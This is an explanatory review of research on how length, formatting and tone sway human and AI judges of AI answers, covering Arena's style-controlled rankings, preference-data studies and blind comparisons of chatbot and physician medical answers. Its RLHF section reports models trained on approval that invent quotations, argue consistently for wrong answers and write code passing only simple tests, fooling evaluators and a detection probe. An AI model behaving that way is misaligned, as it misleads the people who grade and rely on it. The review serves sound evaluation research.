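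The longer explanations made participants more trusting but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, participants who read long explanations gave the right one the higher probability 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who read no explanation, with no real evidence of a difference. Guessing would give 50%. Hosking and colleagues likewise found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers, until the answers began to repeat themselves.

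An AI explanation isn't always more convincing than other evidence. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true with the help of retrieved passages, AI explanations or both. They were less confident in their judgements with explanations alone than with passages. Their confidence in wrong judgements was also too high, averaging above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who spent longer were hardly more accurate, so extra time may not help much if graders spend it rereading the same text.

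Having a model revise a human answer could show how much of an AI answer's appeal comes from its style. Raters had preferred GPT-4o's advice to the top-voted human replies to Reddit posts asking for help with self-discipline. To find out whether that advantage was stylistic, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, had a language model revise both the human and the GPT-4o replies to 25 posts. In one condition the model found and fixed gaps by itself, and in the other it followed suggestions from earlier human raters.

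The 49 raters were online workers who gave advice in their jobs, such as teachers, personal trainers, counsellors and human resources staff. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but admit that the word may not strictly apply. The raters did not know who had written the replies. They gave the human replies that the model had revised by itself higher scores for effectiveness, clarity and supportiveness than earlier raters had given the originals. When they ranked the four revised versions of each reply, the versions that the model had revised by itself also did best overall.

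The preference for the revised replies can't be credited to style. The model was told to keep the writer's voice and make only small edits, but the average human reply grew from 113 words to 317. When the model followed the human suggestions, which came with a length limit, its replies averaged 120 words and ranked last. The winning replies may have won because they were better written, more complete or simply longer. The comparison with the original replies is also loose, because a different group rated the originals alongside different competitors. Nobody rated accuracy, and advice on self-discipline has no set of correct answers to check against, so the preference may have been entirely justified.

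### Formatting

Formatting is easier to isolate because an experimenter can remove headings and bold type without changing the wording. Turning a list into paragraphs requires a little rewriting, but the claims can stay the same.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested mainly AI judges this way. He had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write pairs of answers with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. Soumik and a volunteer then compared 30 of these pairs and chose the answer they would rather read and use. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time (63% for one rater and 50% for the other) and agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs. Soumik excluded a third person's responses because that person picked the first answer every time.

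The margin of error is about 13 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no preference to a fairly strong one. The human check also measured overall preference rather than accuracy. It therefore gives no reason to think that formatting raises perceived accuracy, and it is much too small to rule that out.

Four of the five AI judges chose the formatted version of the same pairs 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Replacing human graders with an AI judge to avoid style bias could therefore increase that bias.

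### Changing style without changing content

Some changes of tone also change the content, because a hedge is part of a claim. In the tenant example, suppose the correct deadline for returning the deposit is 14 days. "The landlord has 30 days" is false. "The landlord may have 30 days, but check your local law" is a weaker claim, and following its advice would reveal the mistake. A lawyer is right to penalise the first answer more heavily than the second, but if she accepts the first and rejects the second, the firm tone has misled her.

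The direction of an effect therefore matters. Graders could be right to mark fewer errors in hedged answers, but it is hard to justify marking more errors in them, or fewer in assertive answers that make the same mistake. Crowdworkers did both in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, so the result deserves attention despite the experiment's confounded design.

The available methods lack either control or realism. Asking a model to write in a new style produces natural answers, but their claims also change. Adding "I am sure" to a fixed answer changes almost nothing else, but the result is only nine words long, and few professionals grade answers that short. A compromise would be to start with finished answers that contain known errors and edit only the words that express certainty. People who don't grade the answers could then check that the versions make the same claims and differ only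 in the certainty expressed. Each grader would see one version of an answer, score its accuracy separately from its quality, and record what she looked up.

Running such an experiment with domain experts would be expensive. Suppose the false acceptance rate is 40% for hedged answers and 65% for assertive ones, as in the earlier example. Researchers would then need about 62 verdicts on wrong answers in each style for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual sample-size formula. If assertiveness raised the rate only from 40% to 50%, they would need nearly 390 per style. Verdicts from the same grader are not fully independent, so the actual numbers would be higher. At an hour per verdict, roughly what OpenAI's professional graders spent on each comparison, detecting the smaller effect would take almost 800 hours of expert time.

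## Preference votes and training on human approval

Public comparison sites avoid the cost of expert grading by asking visitors to vote. Arena, the best known, began as a doctoral project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Nobody tests visitors' knowledge of the subject, and Wen and colleagues point out that anonymous users may spend only about a minute on each evaluation.

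The votes are used to rank the models, and developers can also use them to train new ones. Each vote records an overall preference, so voters' liking for a certain style can affect both the rankings and the training.

### How votes become a ranking

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every AI model a skill *s*, and the probability that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their skills:

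$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Two models with equal skill each have a 50% chance of winning a vote, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. A computer then finds the skills that best fit all the votes. "Skill" here means only the ability to win votes.

Style control adds a term for the difference in style, *z*:

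$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big((s_A - s_B) + b\,(z_A - z_B)\big)$$

The coefficient *b* is the advantage that style gives an answer when skill is equal. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the researchers who introduced the method at Arena, measures style by length, headings, lists and bold type, each with its own coefficient. For each measure, it divides the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

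Suppose model A is slightly better than model B, with a lead of 0.3 in skill. If their answers are equally long, A wins 57% of the votes. Now suppose A writes 200 words and B writes 600. The relative difference in length is (200 − 600) / 800, or −0.5. If *b*, the weight on length, is 1, the total is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and A wins only 45% of the votes. B would rank first unless the ranking controlled for style.

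This works only if the lengths vary. If A always wrote 200 words and B always wrote 600, the votes would fit two explanations equally well: A is better but loses votes because its answers are shorter, or length doesn't matter and B is better. The computer can separate these explanations because A's answers are sometimes nearly as long as B's, and A does better then.

### What changed in 2024

Length affected votes far more than formatting did. LMSYS estimated a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. The researchers normalised each measure first. If this means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, a model with a relative length advantage of one standard deviation would win 56% of votes against an equally skilled model. With the same advantage in lists, headings or bold type, it would win less than 51%.

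Even so, the correction moved some models a long way. The table shows their overall ranks in August 2024, with ties sharing a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

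The changes were larger for some models on prompts that Arena classed as hard. GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from 2nd into a tie for 1st.

Style only partly explains GPT-4o-mini's high position. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading the votes, describes the model's distinctive use of lists and line breaks but also notes that Claude refused too many requests. Refusals are usually short, so a correction for length may attribute some of Claude's losses to brevity when voters were actually objecting to a refusal.

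### How Arena handles style in 2026

Arena still uses style control, but not in every ranking. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley-Terry system with extra terms for style, and Arena has released code that includes them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena returned its ranking of models that search the web to the ordinary formula in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

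Arena has also found biases unrelated to writing. In May 2026 it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary conversations with a single model. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting.

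None of these terms measures assertiveness. In the nearest attempt, Arena added terms for the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answers, as classified by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After Arena corrected for these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. This is not evidence about how certain the answers sounded, because a cheerful or dry answer can be either firm or full of doubt.

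### Whether the correction removes real merit

Preferring an answer because it is on the left is a mistake, since position has no bearing on quality, but a longer answer can be better. In the tenant example, a longer answer might include the exceptions to the deposit deadline, and a tenant would be right to prefer it. Style control would attribute part of that preference to length and lower the score of the model that wrote the more useful answer.

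LMSYS researchers accepted this objection. They described their analysis as observational and noted that when a model explains its reasoning, the answer becomes both longer and better. They planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Such trials would help if people compared versions that make the same claims, as in Soumik's formatting experiment. If the longer version added information, people might prefer it for the information rather than the length.

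Comparing two answers from the same model removes some of the difficulty because the model's general ability is the same for both. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that when most of the answers came from different models, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points on a 100-point scale, after adjusting for each model's average rating. When both answers came from the same model, later in a conversation, the figure was 1.84 points. These later comparisons also differed in other ways. The longer answer can still contain more useful detail, so the remaining effect could reflect a preference for length, content or both.

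Publishing both rankings is a reasonable compromise. The ordinary ranking shows which models people prefer as they are, and the style-controlled ranking estimates which they would prefer if length and formatting were equal. Neither ranks models by accuracy, and style control helps a short false answer as much as a short true one.

### What people reward

Chen and colleagues compared what people said they wanted with what they rewarded. They used data from late 2023, when 1,396 crowdworkers living in 35 countries rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Each person saw up to four answers to the same opening prompt. The answers were short, with a median of 57 words.

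Before they started, participants rated the importance of several qualities. Being "factual and informative" averaged 89 out of 100, just behind being helpful. Yet length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest association with the ratings of any feature that Chen and colleagues measured:

| An increase of one standard deviation in | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
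| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution or caveat | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

These effects are modest compared with the typical 52-point gap between a participant's highest and lowest ratings for one prompt. The near-zero figure for caution does not suggest that voters penalize every caveat, although a safety warning is not the same as doubt about a claim.

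Participants also rated longer answers as more factual and informative. This resembles style bias but may not be, because the question combined the two qualities, and a longer answer can be more informative without being more accurate. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. About 61% of the conversations concerned values or controversial topics, where there is often no agreed answer to check against.

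Some participants knew that they cared about length. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, which suggests that the appeal of longer answers is partly a matter of personal taste.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) gives a similar picture from different voters and a much larger data set, with 1.3 million pairs of long answers and a human preference for each pair. Most of the pairs came from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where users post answers as comments and other users vote on them. A later comment counted as the preferred answer if it had a higher score than an earlier one. A smaller share of the pairs came from Arena's votes on AI answers and from a research collection with both expert and non-expert judges.

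Jahan and colleagues scored about 5,000 pairs of answers for nine qualities and estimated each quality's weight in predicting which answer was preferred. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors had little influence. Together, the nine qualities predicted the preferred answer 68% of the time.

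The low weight for factuality doesn't show that voters ignore facts. An automatic tool assessed factual accuracy, and errors in such measurements usually push a weight towards zero. The weight would also be low if the two answers in most pairs were about equally accurate. A language model scored coherence and completeness, and its scores may partly reflect the same style that appeals to people.

The weight for completeness supports the objection to style control, because complete answers tend to be longer. Voters also somewhat preferred denser wording (weight 0.17). If these scores are sound, voters may have rewarded answers for covering more, and length was partly a by-product.

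### How approval becomes a training target

A ranking can subtract the effect of length afterwards. Training on preferences builds the effect into the model unless the developer removes it first.

RLHF usually has three steps. First, people compare or rate answers. Next, the developer trains a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will rate highly. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models commonly learn from paired votes through the same logistic formula that Arena uses for its ranking, but with a score for each answer instead of each AI model.

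A reward model's scores can be inaccurate because people approve of some wrong answers and the reward model imitates their verdicts imperfectly. Wen and colleagues asked whether a language model trained on such scores would learn to give better answers or only to win approval for bad ones.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

The reading experiment used Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. The model had to read a long passage, choose between two possible answers to a question, and argue for its choice. The researchers first trained it to imitate existing answers and arguments. They then applied RLHF with two reward models and compared the results with the starting model.

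One reward model was specific to the task and was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, made without a time limit. The other was general and was trained on Arena's preference votes.

For programming, Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder 7B. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they watched how students checked programs. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's existing tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different students' verdicts.

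Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after RLHF. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question and could see the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts, so evaluators had a reason to look for errors.

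| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF mainly because they accepted more wrong ones.

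Under the task-specific reward, the rise in approval understates the damage. Let *W* be the change in the number of wrong answers accepted per 100 questions, and *R* the change in right answers accepted. If correctness stayed exactly the same, then

$$R + W = 6.0, \qquad W - R = 15.6$$

because accepting a wrong answer adds an error, while accepting a right one removes an error. This gives *W* = 10.8 and *R* = −4.8. Evaluators accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 questions and about 5 fewer right ones. Someone who looked only at approval would have seen a modest improvement, when the evaluators had become worse than a coin toss.

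Chance or laziness is unlikely to explain the higher error rates. Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators under the task-specific reward, 76% under the reward from Arena votes and 90% in programming. The readers used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them.

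Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The problem was therefore training on a reward that some wrong answers could receive, rather than further training itself.

### Style and the other causes

The experiment shows that training for approval can raise the false acceptance rate, but it doesn't show that assertive or fluent wording caused the increase. RLHF changed the evidence, the arguments and the programs as well as the wording, and nobody measured assertiveness.

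In the reading task, the models invented evidence before and after RLHF, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. The earlier ones were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one answer about open-access journals, the trained model invented quotations full of statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The same quotations might have fooled the evaluator even in a calm, hesitant answer. The model also picked out real passages that seemed to support a wrong choice.

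The arguments also became more consistent. The starting model sometimes began by defending one choice and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistake. The trained model defended one choice throughout and made subtler reasoning errors. This change is closer to fluency, since a consistent argument is easier to follow, but consistency is also a feature of good reasoning. Evaluators were right to treat contradictions as a bad sign, and they lost a useful clue when the contradictions disappeared.

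After RLHF, the incorrect programs were harder to read, with more complicated structures and fewer separate functions, so the programming result has little to do with fluent writing. Students struggled to follow the logic and relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the first test a student tried.

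This result is less surprising given that Wen and colleagues gave full marks to programs that passed two simple tests, so training did not reward handling difficult cases. Students who also used simple tests then missed the programs' failures on those cases. This is a realistic danger wherever the grader's check resembles the training reward, but better tests would fix it even if graders responded to style as they do now.

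For reading, the closest equivalent is a rule requiring graders to check that every quotation in an answer appears in the passage. This would catch invented quotations, however confident the answer sounded, but not genuine ones taken out of context. Graders could rarely apply it to a long passage in three minutes.

### How far the result extends

Time pressure probably made the effect larger. Even before RLHF, readers were wrong on more than 40% of questions, when guessing would have made them wrong on half, so many had little idea of the answer themselves and had to rely on the argument in front of them. Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' ability or time, and acknowledge that more capable evaluators might give different results. They also asked only whether an answer was correct, and suggest that evaluators might be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback.

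Developers can't rely on skimming a few answers to catch the problem, since those answers may persuade them too. Wen and colleagues also tested an automatic check, called a probe, which is a small program that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It did hardly better than chance on the models that had learned through RLHF to mislead, though it worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

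Companies were still optimising models for votes in 2025. Willison (2025) quoted Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This version fell in the rankings when Arena corrected for tone, emojis and formatting, so part of its success with voters seems to have come from style. But the votes don't show whether it also persuaded people of more false claims.

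Wen and colleagues' figures come from small models trained on narrow tasks and are a poor estimate of the effect in current systems. Measuring that effect would require the same before-and-after comparison on a current model. Isolating the effect of style would require rewriting that model's answers without changing their evidence or reasoning.

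## Blind comparisons of AI answers with professionals' answers

Professionals might be harder to impress than anonymous voters and students. The most evidence comes from medicine, because many patients' questions already have a written answer from a physician. Researchers give the same questions to a chatbot and ask clinicians to compare the two answers without telling them who wrote which. In some studies the clinicians strongly preferred the chatbot's answers, and in others they preferred the physicians' answers or were evenly split.

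### The forum study

The best-known comparison uses r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks medical questions and volunteers reply. Moderators check the credentials of self-described physicians. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 195 questions that physicians had answered there in October 2022. Two months later they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

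Three health professionals, from a team working in fields such as paediatrics, internal medicine and oncology, rated each pair of answers. They saw the answers in random order, with phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence" removed. They chose the better answer, then scored each one from 1 to 5 for the quality of its information and for empathy.

The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. By their average scores, 78.5% of the chatbot's answers were good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. The chatbot's answers were about four times as long, averaging 211 words against 52.

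The chatbot's lead shrank when the physicians wrote more. Evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 71.4% of comparisons when the physician's answer was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. If the sample divides evenly at the median, they preferred the chatbot's answer about 86% of the time when the physician's was in the shorter half.

This comparison doesn't show how evaluators would rate equally long answers. Only a quarter of the physicians' answers had 62 words or more, while three quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. Physicians who write more also tend to include more information, so the evaluators could have been responding to length, content or both.

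In one published example, a patient had splashed bleach in an eye. The physician thought the patient would be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number of a poison control line. The chatbot left out the number but explained how to rinse the eye, said to do so for at least 15 minutes, and listed the symptoms that needed urgent attention. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, and an eye specialist checking every word might have done the same.

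Evaluators didn't always prefer the answer that scored higher for information quality. One patient asked whether to see a doctor after a head injury. The physician's answer listed the warning signs and scored 4.67 for quality, against 4.33 for the chatbot's. All three evaluators still preferred the chatbot's answer, which scored much higher for empathy. On a question about a lingering cough, the chatbot's answer scored slightly higher for quality, but two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's, which suggested a particular decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma.

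Evaluators could consider accuracy when they scored quality, but they did not rate it separately or check specifically for invented information. They were also coauthors of the paper, which Ayers and colleagues acknowledge could have biased them. Nobody counted the errors in the answers, so the number the evaluators missed is unknown. The study shows that health professionals preferred GPT-3.5's answers over short replies from volunteers, but not that good writing hid the chatbot's mistakes.

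### Lay readers and the stated author

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, repeated the comparison with American adults recruited online and 65 of the same questions. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one answer and rated it from 1 to 5. The researchers randomly chose the answer and whether they labeled it as a physician's or a chatbot's, so some labels were false.

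| Answer and description | Quality | Trust | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's answer, described as a physician's | 3.22 | 3.12 | 2.58 |
| Physician's answer, described as a chatbot's | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.33 |
| Chatbot's answer, described as a physician's | 4.19 | 3.94 | 3.65 |
| Chatbot's answer, described as a chatbot's | 3.94 | 3.58 | 3.30 |

The text affected participants' ratings more than its stated author did. When the stated author was the same, participants trusted the chatbot's answers 0.82 points more than the physicians'. Describing an answer as a physician's raised trust by 0.36 points, whoever had written it. The stated author changed quality ratings less, by 0.12 to 0.25 points.

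The size of this effect is uncertain because the researchers excluded about 40% of the people they recruited, including those who could not name the stated author. Two thirds of the remaining 1,454 participants had read an answer described as a physician's. If the researchers used the physician and chatbot descriptions equally often, they must have excluded far more people who had read an answer described as a chatbot's. Those who remained may have been unusually attentive to the description.

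Research assistants who didn't know which answers came from the chatbot also coded 13 features of the text. They rated the chatbot's answers as more structured, more attentive to the patient's situation and richer in biomedical information. The physicians' answers seemed more rushed, which was the largest difference (d = 1.82). Medical jargon was equally common in both. Step-by-step structure is partly formatting, but biomedical information is content, so these results don't separate an attractive style from a more useful answer.

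Readers' preference for the chatbot's answers probably wasn't due to a more certain tone. The assistants found slightly more directive language in the physicians' answers, and in the examples from the forum study, the physicians were often blunter too. One told a patient with a worrying lump that it was "Not an emergency", while the chatbot explained that it couldn't diagnose the lump without an examination. However, directive language isn't the same as assertiveness, and nobody coded how certain the answers sounded. If style played a part, fluency, length and a less hurried manner are more likely explanations.

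### Later results in the chatbot's favour

In *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions* (Brooks, Blankson and colleagues, 2026), 52 physicians each ranked three answers to each of three questions from the same forum between March and May 2025. A verified physician had written one answer, GPT-4 another and Meta AI the third. GPT-4's answer ranked above the physician's in 78% of 150 comparisons, nearly the same share as GPT-3.5's answers had in the forum study.

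The researchers drew the physicians' answers from recent ones that forum users had rated highly, so GPT-4's higher ranking did not come from comparison with the forum's worst replies. The survey had too few respondents to compare regions. Almost half worked in North America, and only one worked in Europe. More than half had practised for under five years, although the nine with over 15 years' experience also ranked the AI answers above the physicians'.

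Brooks and colleagues suggest that the AI answers may have won because they were more fluent, better organised and better formatted, but they did not test this. Respondents ranked the answers by how appropriately they answered the question, so the rankings reflect overall preference. The researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have prioritised accuracy and others clarity.

Several other studies concern empathy, and the meta-analysis *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, July 2026) combined four of them. AI answers scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than physicians' answers (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.60). If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen AI answer would score higher than a randomly chosen physician's answer about 76% of the time.

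The studies behind that average differ greatly, and Richter and colleagues are inconsistent about which four they combined. They searched only for work published by March 2025, so the models were mostly versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Empathy has no direct bearing on accuracy, but it could affect accuracy ratings through the halo effect. In the forum study, empathy and quality scores had a correlation of 0.59 for physicians' answers and 0.32 for the chatbot's. The correlations could reflect a halo effect, or careful physicians may write answers that are both kinder and more informative.

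One study in the meta-analysis did include separate ratings of correctness, and GPT-4 still scored higher than the experts. Armbruster and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers to 100 patients' questions from a German website with those of expert physicians. Richter and colleagues report that the physicians who rated the answers gave GPT-4 4.51 out of 5 for correctness and the experts 3.55, and found fewer potentially harmful suggestions in GPT-4's answers.

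The patients in that study rated even the few GPT-4 answers that physicians considered potentially harmful as highly useful. A confident or kind tone may have reassured them, but they may also have lacked the knowledge to recognise the danger however the answers were worded.

### Drug queries from hospital staff

The chatbot did much worse when the questions came from health professionals. Hannover Medical School has a centre that advises hospital staff on drug treatment. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, gave GPT-3.5 the text of 70 consecutive queries the centre received between June and October 2023. Nearly all concerned a particular patient, and more than half involved the combined effects of several drugs. The centre's experts typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on an answer, and a senior physician had to approve it.

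Three doctors with 1, 4 and 23 years of experience compared the answers without being told who had written them. They preferred the centre's answer in 97% to 100% of cases. They also recorded whether they noticed any factual errors and rated the language from 1 to 5. The table shows how many of the 70 answers each doctor marked as containing errors and the median language scores.

| Evaluator's experience | Centre's answers with errors | Chatbot's answers with errors | Language: centre | Language: chatbot |
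|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 32 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 years | 5 | 23 | 5 | 5 |
| 23 years | 12 | 39 | 4 | 3 |

The doctors noticed wrong information three to eight times as often in the chatbot's answers as in the centre's. Some errors would be obvious to most physicians. GPT-3.5 described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative. The worst errors in the centre's answers were omissions, such as not mentioning that two drugs together increase the risk of bleeding.

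The chatbot did poorly despite its fluent prose, but the doctors may still have missed many errors. They agreed closely about which answer was better but much less about which answers contained errors. If the most experienced doctor was right about all 39 chatbot answers he marked as wrong, the doctor with four years' experience wrongly accepted at least 16 of them (41%), and the doctor with one year's experience at least 7 (18%).

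The doctor who noticed the fewest errors in the chatbot's answers was also the only one who rated its language as highly as the centre's. Fluency bias could explain this, but so could general leniency, and one doctor's ratings aren't enough to tell which.

### Messages from cancer patients

GPT-4 came much closer to physicians in Bai, Wang and colleagues' (2025) *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*. The researchers collected 4,257 written consultations from 17 oncologists in China and gave GPT-4 the patient's side of each. Three oncologists rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety. Twenty cancer patients rated them for completeness and trustworthiness, and both groups rated empathy.

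When patients wanted an explanation of symptoms or test results, the oncologists judged 92.4% of GPT-4's answers fully accurate, compared with 95.1% of the physicians'. When patients wanted help with treatment decisions, the figures were 96.9% and 98.0%. Bai and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was significantly less accurate only for treatment decisions. This is doubtful, because the gap was larger for explanations, and a standard test on the published counts gives stronger evidence of a difference there.

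Patients' trust did not follow these accuracy scores. Patients found 93% of the physicians' answers about treatment at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's, although the oncologists had found a difference of about one percentage point in accuracy. Patients trusted the physicians' and GPT-4's explanations about equally.

Patients trusted GPT-4's answers less than the oncologists' answers, which suggests that patients don't always overrate polished AI writing. GPT-4's generic advice may have put them off. Many of the oncologists already knew their patients, while GPT-4 had only the messages and could not ask questions. In one case, a patient with a history of breast cancer had persistent back pain. GPT-4 attributed it to a muscle or joint problem, but a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread.

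Oncologists and patients also disagreed about empathy. Among answers that explained symptoms or results, oncologists rated 76% of GPT-4's and 6% of the physicians' "great" or "excellent" for empathy. Patients gave these ratings to 57% of GPT-4's answers and 62% of the physicians'. Bai and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have read completeness as empathy, while patients found the long answers confusing. Clinicians' ratings of a chatbot's manner therefore don't reliably predict how patients will receive it.

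### Autism and bowel disease

*Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 239 questions about autism from a paid Chinese consultation website. Three senior physicians compared the original answers from the website's physicians with answers from GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu. The raters preferred the physicians' answers in 46.9% of evaluations, GPT-4's in 34.9% and ERNIE Bot's in 18.3%.

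Evaluators preferred the physicians' answers to GPT-4's because they rated them more useful and relevant, although GPT-4 scored higher for empathy. The physicians were better at handling requests such as those for Chinese books on autism or the name of a specialist. For correctness, the physicians scored 3.66 out of 5 and GPT-4 scored 3.73, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three specialists and three patients compared GPT-3.5's answers to 263 questions with the answers in a book about inflammatory bowel disease. Eight specialists had compiled most of the book, with contributions from 55 other practitioners and a few patients. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 up to three extra prompts when it misunderstood a term.

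Evaluators preferred GPT-3.5 in 48.4% of 1,578 comparisons, which was not clearly different from half. They rated its answers as more complete, but the average accuracy scores were almost identical, at 4.12 for GPT-3.5 and 4.11 for the book. The patients, however, rated GPT-3.5 as more accurate, while the specialists rated the book as more accurate. The evidence for the specialists' preference was weaker.

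Style bias might explain this disagreement, if readers without medical training rated the answers as more accurate than specialists did because they were complete and orderly. Yan and colleagues suggest that the patients lacked the knowledge to judge the facts. But there was no answer key, and the specialists may have recognised and favoured their own profession's way of writing. With only three people in each group, a single unusual grader could also account for much of the disagreement.

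The accuracy scores for GPT-3.5's answers also correlated with the scores for overall quality (0.84) and completeness (0.76). Good answers may be both accurate and complete, but a halo effect would produce the same correlations.

Richter and colleagues mistakenly report this study's overall quality scores as its empathy scores. This probably had little effect on their average, because the study found only small differences in both.

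### Why the results differ

The next table compares the five studies that asked evaluators which answer they preferred.

| Study | Where the human answers came from | AI model | Result | AI's accuracy, if scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteers on a forum | GPT-3.5 | Chatbot preferred, 79% | Not scored |
| Brooks and colleagues | Volunteers on the same forum | GPT-4 | GPT-4 preferred, 78% | Not scored |
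| Krichevsky and colleagues | Hospital drug information centre | GPT-3.5 | Physicians preferred, 97–100% | Much lower |
| He and colleagues | Paid consultations | GPT-4 | Physicians 47%, GPT-4 35% | About equal |
| Yan and colleagues | Specialists' book | GPT-3.5 | About even | About equal |

This pattern is consistent with differences in the effort behind the human answers. The chatbot easily beat unpaid forum volunteers, who can stop after a sentence or two, but it did not beat physicians who were paid for a consultation, wrote for a book or worked at a centre where a senior colleague checked every answer. He and colleagues also suggest that physicians may work harder when patients pay. Beating a forum post is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot writes better than a physician working carefully.

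Question difficulty also matters. A sensible general answer may be enough for someone who has splashed bleach in an eye, but not for a surgeon asking how several drugs will interact in a patient with failing kidneys. The hardest questions also received some of the most careful human answers, so these studies can't separate the effects of difficulty and effort. A better test would have the same physicians answer the same questions twice, once in two minutes and once with as much time as they wanted.

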